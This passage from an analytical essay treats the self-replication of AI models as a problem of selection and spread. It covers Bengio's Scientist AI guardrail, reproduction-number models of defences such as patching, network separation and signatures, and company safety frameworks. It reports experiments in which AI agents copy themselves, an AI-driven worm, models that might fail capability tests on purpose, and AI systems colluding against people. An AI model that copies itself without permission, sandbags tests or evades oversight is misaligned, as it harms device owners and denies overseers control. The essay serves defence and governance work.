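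Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even very high intelligence can serve a small goal. A translation system gains nothing from running after it finishes translating a sentence, so instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it.

Some services would propose answers and others would criticise them. Drexler thinks people could prevent the services from colluding by using many different systems, giving them different information and clearing their memory between problems. Any one critic could then expose a deceptive answer.

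These services could still be subject to selection. Comparing evolution with engineering, Drexler writes that software, unlike organisms, doesn't have to exist continuously, but that new instances arise simply by downloading files. Developers then keep, modify or discard them. Drexler calls the tendencies that emerge from these local incentives "tropisms". For example, software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation is less likely to be scrapped. This tendency looks like self-preservation, but Drexler says that calling it a will is like attributing a will to an economy.

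Drexler also warns that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, as they did among our ancestors, and that people might deliberately build agents to make as much money as possible. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (comprehensive AI services) adds that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks. If the services share a foundation model, critics may have the same blind spots as the systems they check.

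### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to keep a single powerful system but remove its goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would average over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T),

where X is the question, Y is a possible answer, D is the data and T is a theory. P(T | D) is the weight given to a theory, which is higher if the theory is simple and fits the data well.

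If two equally weighted theories put an action's chance of causing serious harm at 1% and 39%, the Scientist AI would report 20%, while a system that had settled on the first theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues propose using these estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if the chance of harm is above a set limit. The guardrail would be useful even if that system had no bad goal, because the estimate concerns what the action would do, not why the system proposed it.

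The design includes several measures to keep the predictor from acquiring goals:

- Contextualisation: the training data distinguish facts from statements about them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence only that the company said so. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the non-profit that Bengio founded, this keeps the predictor from learning to imitate the goals and deceptions in human writing.
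- Consequence invariance: training rewards accuracy, not the effects that a prediction has on the world. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* calls this one of two key ingredients, along with contextualisation.
- No lasting memory: each question starts a fresh run, so the system cannot carry a plan from one question to the next.
- A preference for simplicity: every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight. A theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start with 1/1,024 of the weight.

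In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for the predictor. Bengio and colleagues had acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for building such a predictor only on fairly short theories in particular fields. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

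In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This is reassuring about a single training run but less so about a large population of altered copies, because selection can make a rare variant common once it exists.

A lack of goals doesn't prevent people from copying the predictor's weights, altering them or choosing among the results. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could use the predictor to build an agent, which he expects to keep the safety guarantees. Someone else could build an agent without those guarantees.

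Selection could also weaken the guardrail without creating an agent. Suppose two companies use the same honest predictor, but one blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of serious harm and the other sets the limit at 5%. The second company's agents will finish more work, and rivals may copy its setting, which would weaken the protection even though the predictor remains honest. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and international treaties. *AI Safety* recommends independent verification and operational controls around the predictor.

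Bengio and colleagues also claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they describe. That may be true of an AI that takes control from people, but the Slammer worm did its damage with no goals and hardly any intelligence.

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

A tendency test measures what a model does when it has a choice, as in the Agent Matrix study. A capability test, such as RepliBench, measures what it can do when someone tells it to try. Both affect how far copies spread:

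R = n × d × p,

where n is the number of opportunities each copy has, d is the chance that it tries to copy itself at each one, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Here are two hypothetical models with ten opportunities per copy:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying without instructions (d) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of success when it tries (p) | 80% | 2% |
| R without instructions | 0.08 | 0.10 |
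| R if it always tries | 8 | 0.2 |

A tendency test would make B look more dangerous, but only A could sustain an outbreak. To do so, A needs only a reason to try every time, such as a criminal's prompt or a file left by an earlier copy. Prompts, further training and selection can all change a tendency. A capability result is useful no matter who supplies the aim, or whether anyone does. It also matters for rogue agents, since Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system would need sufficient skill in areas such as cyberattacks to escape human control.

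A model's low capability score can rise later. In Anthropic's October experiment, notes from earlier copies raised the success rate. A model with a hidden aim might also fail on purpose, so capability tests depend partly on tests for deception. When two models are equally capable, as Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 were in the Agent Matrix study, tendency tests are still the better guide to which one to use.

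### Fewer dangerous variants, and open weights

People whose threat models centre on agents have a good reply to the argument from selection. Selection can only spread variants that exist, and aligning models well produces fewer dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 100 new systems a month, and one in 1,000 would copy itself without permission. The average wait for the first such system is ten months. If better training makes them one in 100,000, the average wait is 1,000 months, or about 83 years. A hundredfold improvement therefore makes the delay a hundred times longer if no dangerous variant exists yet, whereas it only doubled the delay when bad systems were already spreading.

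Well-aligned models could also help with defence. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that would work with people to stop any system from exploiting others or seizing control. Such a group could find and stop copies that had no goals. The group would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be catastrophic if its members colluded against people. Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to work against any restrictions that keep these systems dependent on humans.

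The estimate of an 83-year wait assumes that dangerous variants arise only by mistake. But anyone can train an open-weight model further to undo its refusals, or run it without its developer's filters. One person can therefore deliberately make the variant that careful training had made rare. Open-weight models are also the easiest to copy, and both Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm spread them.

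*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), summarised on the FAR.AI page *Yoshua Bengio*, identifies 16 technical challenges in managing the risks of open-weight models, from training data to monitoring. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so the developer needs to test before release what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Well-aligned closed models could still help defend against altered open ones, especially if the closed models were more capable.

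## Safety measures aimed at copying and selection

Even when nobody can withdraw a model from circulation, defenders can make it harder for its copies to multiply, and they can do this without knowing what the copies are for. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection whether it comes from a rogue agent, a criminal's worm or a program following an instruction it inherited.

### The three parts of R

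We can write the reproduction number as

R = c × p × L,

where:

- c is the number of machines each copy contacts per day.
- p is the chance that a contact produces a new working copy.
- L is the number of days a copy lasts before it stops or somebody removes it.

In the growth equation for worms, K is c × p, where c is the number of machines each copy contacts per day and p is the fraction of those contacts that succeed. If each copy contacts ten machines a day, one contact in ten succeeds, and a copy lasts three days, then R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 10 × 0.1 × 3 = 3.

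If defenders protect a fraction f of the machines, chosen at random, R falls to 3 × (1 − f). Growth stops when this is below 1, so they have to protect just over two thirds of the machines. For any starting R, they need

f > 1 − 1/R.

Public health officials use the same formula to estimate how many people they need to vaccinate.

| Starting R | Share of machines to protect |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (a rough figure for the Toronto worm) | 33% |
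| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 43 (Code Red, if each machine stayed infected for a day) | 98% |

Pushing R well below 1 is much safer than pushing it just below 1, because new variants can still arise while the copies are dying out. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and R starts at 3. If defenders protect 70% of machines, R falls to 0.9, and the copies will make about 9,000 more before they disappear. If defenders protect 90%, R falls to 0.3, and the copies will make only about 430 more. If each new copy has a one in 10,000 chance of being a variant that can get past the protection, the chance that at least one such variant arises is about 59% in the first case and 4% in the second.

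The formula also assumes that protected and unprotected machines are evenly mixed. Suppose half of all machines are in offices where every machine is protected, and the other half are home devices, only a third of which are protected. The overall protected share is still two thirds. But if copies on home devices mostly contact other home devices, R among them is 2, and the outbreak continues there.

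Because R is the product of three parts, several modest measures can lower it as much as one drastic measure. For example, cutting each part by a third reduces R from 3 to 0.89. A capable agent might find another route, which would raise p again, so a system's goals can affect how long a defence lasts. Defenders can still check whether the defence is working by counting copies.

### Patching, separation and access

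Patching lowers p by repairing the weaknesses that copies use, but Guan and colleagues expect it to work less well against a worm like theirs, which devises its own attacks. Suppose a machine could have any of five weaknesses, and each is present on 10% of machines. A worm that relies on one of them succeeds 10% of the time, and fixing that weakness everywhere stops it. A worm that can use all five succeeds on

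1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

of machines, and fixing one weakness everywhere only reduces this to 34%. Making all five half as common reduces it to 23%. Against such a worm, it is better to keep machines generally up to date than to rush out a single repair.

Defenders also need to patch quickly. The Toronto worm read published security advice and used it to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. Defenders need the same advice to know what to repair, so withholding it would hurt them too. Organisations put off patching partly because it takes staff time and sometimes breaks working software. In October 2024, Anthropic published a proposal to restrict the access of any staff computer that fell behind on critical updates, but few owners of cheap television boxes have anyone to manage updates for them.

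Separating networks lowers c, because a copy in one part of an organisation cannot contact machines in another. It could also hinder the Toronto worm, whose copies on weak devices sent their questions to a model running on an infected machine with a graphics processor. If separation blocked that link, the copies on weak devices could no longer work out new attacks. Separation is inconvenient, however, because staff and programs also use those connections.

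Some copies might rent computers instead of breaking into them, as the self-funding agents that eggsyntax described would do. Cloud providers can make this harder by checking customers' identities. *RepliBench*, UK AISI's own summary of its 2025 tests, reports that models were good at using cloud providers' websites and choosing suitable machines, but completely failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity document. The institute expected newer image generators to substantially improve the results, so the failure is weak evidence about models in late 2026. Identity checks also invade privacy and exclude honest customers without the right documents. They don't stop copies from running on hacked computers, so if half of a population's new copies are on rented machines and half on hacked ones, a perfect identity check would halve R, which would still leave 1.5 in the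 example.

Protecting a model's weights prevents copies of that model from being made in the first place. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve changes that could expose the weights, give staff only temporary access, and plant fake weights to reveal intruders. Such controls slow down researchers who have good reasons to use the weights. They work against spies, careless employees and the model itself, but they cannot protect weights that a company has already published.

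A company that hosts a model can also cut off an agent that depends on that model, which reduces L for all of the agent's copies at once. Guan and colleagues call such central controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm because it runs an open-weight model on stolen machines.

### Finding and removing copies

Faster removal lowers L. The speed needed depends on how quickly the copies multiply. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, so the number of copies on cheap devices might double every three days. K would then be (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 per day, and removing each copy within about 4.3 days on average would bring R below 1. The equivalent removal time was 33 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer. This is the most encouraging difference between AI models and earlier worms. But if removal took ten days, the median time that companies reportedly take to detect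 an intruder, R would be about 2.3, and defenders would also have to protect about 57% of the devices to bring it below 1.

A spreading model's large file transfers might reveal it on home connections as well as on company networks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that internet providers could detect these transfers and quarantine the customers involved. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could instead download its weights again from a public site, in which case the site's operators would be better placed to notice. With either kind of monitoring, companies watch more of what people do online, and some will disconnect innocent customers by mistake.

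Owners may ignore a warning if their device still works, as happened with Conficker. Making internet providers responsible for infected devices would help, but they would have to pay for work that mostly benefits other networks.

Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses. This could be a cheap form of security testing when run on an organisation's own network with its permission. Letting such a program spread freely could overload networks, as the Nachi worm did.

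In October 2026, Anthropic advised making systems harder to infect while also preparing for a world where replicators are "here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). That seems sensible, since Conficker and Mozi lasted for years with nobody maintaining them. Preparing means limiting the damage each copy can do as well as the number of copies, for example by keeping backups and giving household devices no access to anything important.

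The likely computing power of such a population helps show what to prepare for. According to Stanciuc, the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes, but a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. It could run around 133,000 copies of a model, each split across 15 boxes, but each copy would be too slow to plan well against the people defending against it. The network could still flood websites with traffic, as the Mirai botnet did with fewer devices.

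### Limiting inherited differences

Other measures, such as requiring digital signatures, allow copying but reduce the variation that selection needs. A publisher signs a program with a secret key, and each computer checks the signature before running it. If even one bit has changed, the check fails and the program does not run. Anthropic's 2024 plans included allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and requiring software packages to carry a record of their origin. Companies could check a model's weights in the same way, so altered weights would not run.

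The Price equation shows how much this could help. If the number of copies an individual leaves rises in a straight line with some trait, w = a + bz, the selection term becomes

Δz̄ = b × Var(z) / w̄,

where Var(z) is the variance of the trait, the square of its typical spread. Halving the spread of inherited differences therefore makes selection four times slower. With no inherited differences, selection stops, even if nobody knows which traits would have been dangerous.

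But identical copies can still spread, as Slammer's did, and an attack that works on one will work on all of them. Removing variation therefore makes a population easier both to recognise and to attack. Signatures protect only computers that check them, and the neglected devices a worm would use are the least likely to check them.

Even if a model's weights are fixed, the text its copies pass on can change. In Anthropic's October experiment, notes left by earlier copies raised the success rate at setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%. If setting up the model were the only obstacle and each copy had two attempts, R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) would be 0.9 without the notes and almost 1.7 with them.

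Developers could make an agent's memory expire after each task, or require a person to approve any instructions it hands to another agent. This would make agents less useful, because the notes that might help an agent spread also help it work for its owner. Freezing the weights of all models would also prevent people from adapting open-weight models to new languages or specialised work. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents keep notes for their own tasks but require approval before they pass those notes to copies.

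### Changing what gets copied

Most copying of AI systems is legal and deliberate, and a successful product is meant to have a reproduction number (R) above 1. Safety measures for this kind of copying aim to change which variants are copied most. Liability does this by making harmful variants less profitable.

The coding assistant variant described earlier gained 5% more copies each round because of its awkward file format. Suppose the supplier makes $100 on each copy of either version, and that one in 100 copies of the variant causes a customer to lose $1,000, an average of $10 per copy. If courts make the supplier pay for half of these losses, it earns $95 on each copy of the variant. It can sell 105 copies of the variant for every 100 ordinary copies, but they would bring in $9,975 instead of $10,000, so a supplier interested only in profit would drop the variant. If courts trace only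 a third of the losses to the supplier, the 105 copies bring in $10,150 and the variant continues to spread.

Strict liability would make suppliers pay for damage regardless of fault, so courts would not need to establish that anyone had intended the losses or that the software had a goal. However, it could discourage companies from selling useful products or publishing open weights. It also requires someone to sue, but nobody identified the Slammer worm's author, and a model that many people have altered may have no clear supplier.

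Purchasing rules work through demand. A government that bought 5% of the supplier's copies could cancel the variant's 5% advantage by refusing to buy it, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. A government can therefore have an effect without buying most of the market. But buyers have to recognise the trait they want to avoid, and in Harris's model, selection can favour deception when they can't. Long lists of requirements also favour large suppliers that can afford the paperwork.

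Cooperation between firms addresses the competition that Critch and Hendrycks describe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite turned the more ambitious protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

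Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safety measure if doing so costs Anthropic about the same or less, but it doesn't promise to delay for this.

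Good safety practices could then spread from company to company, much as commercially successful ones do. The hard case is when some competitors are careful and others are not. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but does not commit to it. Its reasoning supports the institutional view that competition can weaken safety commitments, although the company also had an interest in making its own promises more flexible. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It would prefer to have outside bodies judge the safety of all leading developers' systems, which would slow every developer somewhat but leave their relative positions much the same.

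### How current rules treat self-replication

Early statements on AI safety treated self-replication as a danger in itself. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In May, ministers from more than two dozen countries issued a statement in Seoul that listed autonomous replication among the ways an AI system might evade human oversight.

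Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires companies with the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. It lists self-replication as one possible source of this risk and classes it as a capability, while it classes power-seeking as a tendency.

The leading companies gave self-replication a lower priority. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", and its highest risk level covered a model able to survive and replicate without help. The April 2025 revision made autonomous replication a "Research Category". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that capabilities in these categories could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. To meet them, a risk has to be plausible, measurable,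 severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI continues to develop threat models and tests for the research categories.

The later experiments make self-replication more plausible and easier to measure, but they provide less evidence about severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, far below this threshold. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it is hopeless to defend only against threats that people can describe in detail, especially for autonomous replication. This objection is stronger if copies can vary, because nobody can list in advance the variants that selection will favour.

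OpenAI's other categories cover part of the danger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It did not need evidence that Astra had a goal of attacking anyone. The cybersecurity category would cover a model that could break into many machines, whether or not it copied itself, but might not cover one that spread by renting servers.

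OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines loss of control broadly, to include being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A population of mindless copies could meet this definition. The same passage covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This too describes what a model does, although these crimes normally require intent in a human.

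Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which would prompt further testing and preparation. It said it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that replication at the level it had first considered did not require the stronger safeguards. Higher success rates in later experiments do not by themselves refute this judgement, which was about how much harm such a model could do, but they are a reason to revisit it because the abilities are no longer at the level the company first considered.

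Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, has no threshold for self-replication. The closest threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It applies if such a system could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely, whether somebody directed it towards that end deliberately or inadvertently. Anthropic expects this to matter most in the near term for systems working inside AI companies. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore examines what Anthropic's models could do covertly and how likely they are to be misaligned.

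Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its May 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added others for reasoning that might let a model undermine human control.

None of these documents requires proof of intent:

| Document | Status of self-replication | What matters |
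|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | A red line | Capability |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | A way to evade oversight | Capability or tendency |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A possible source of loss of control | Capability, with related tendencies also considered |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A subject for research, with no threshold | Capability, for the risks it does track |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No threshold of its own | Capability and how people use the system; evidence about tendency can support a safety case |
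| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No threshold of its own | Capability |

Even so, goals have become more important in the company frameworks. Anthropic's misalignment threshold and Google DeepMind's reasoning thresholds describe systems that could scheme against people, and a simple replicator would not meet these thresholds. Prioritising goals is reasonable for a company worried about the large models in its own data centres, which it can monitor and switch off.

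The company frameworks fit the October experiment less well. GLM-5.2, which directed the copying, came from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the forecast was about much smaller open-weight models. As Nolan notes, no company controls where such models run. Rules for when a developer should delay its next model cannot remove copies of another developer's model from a television box. Removing them depends on the box's makers, its owner and the internet provider, who have no role in the company frameworks.
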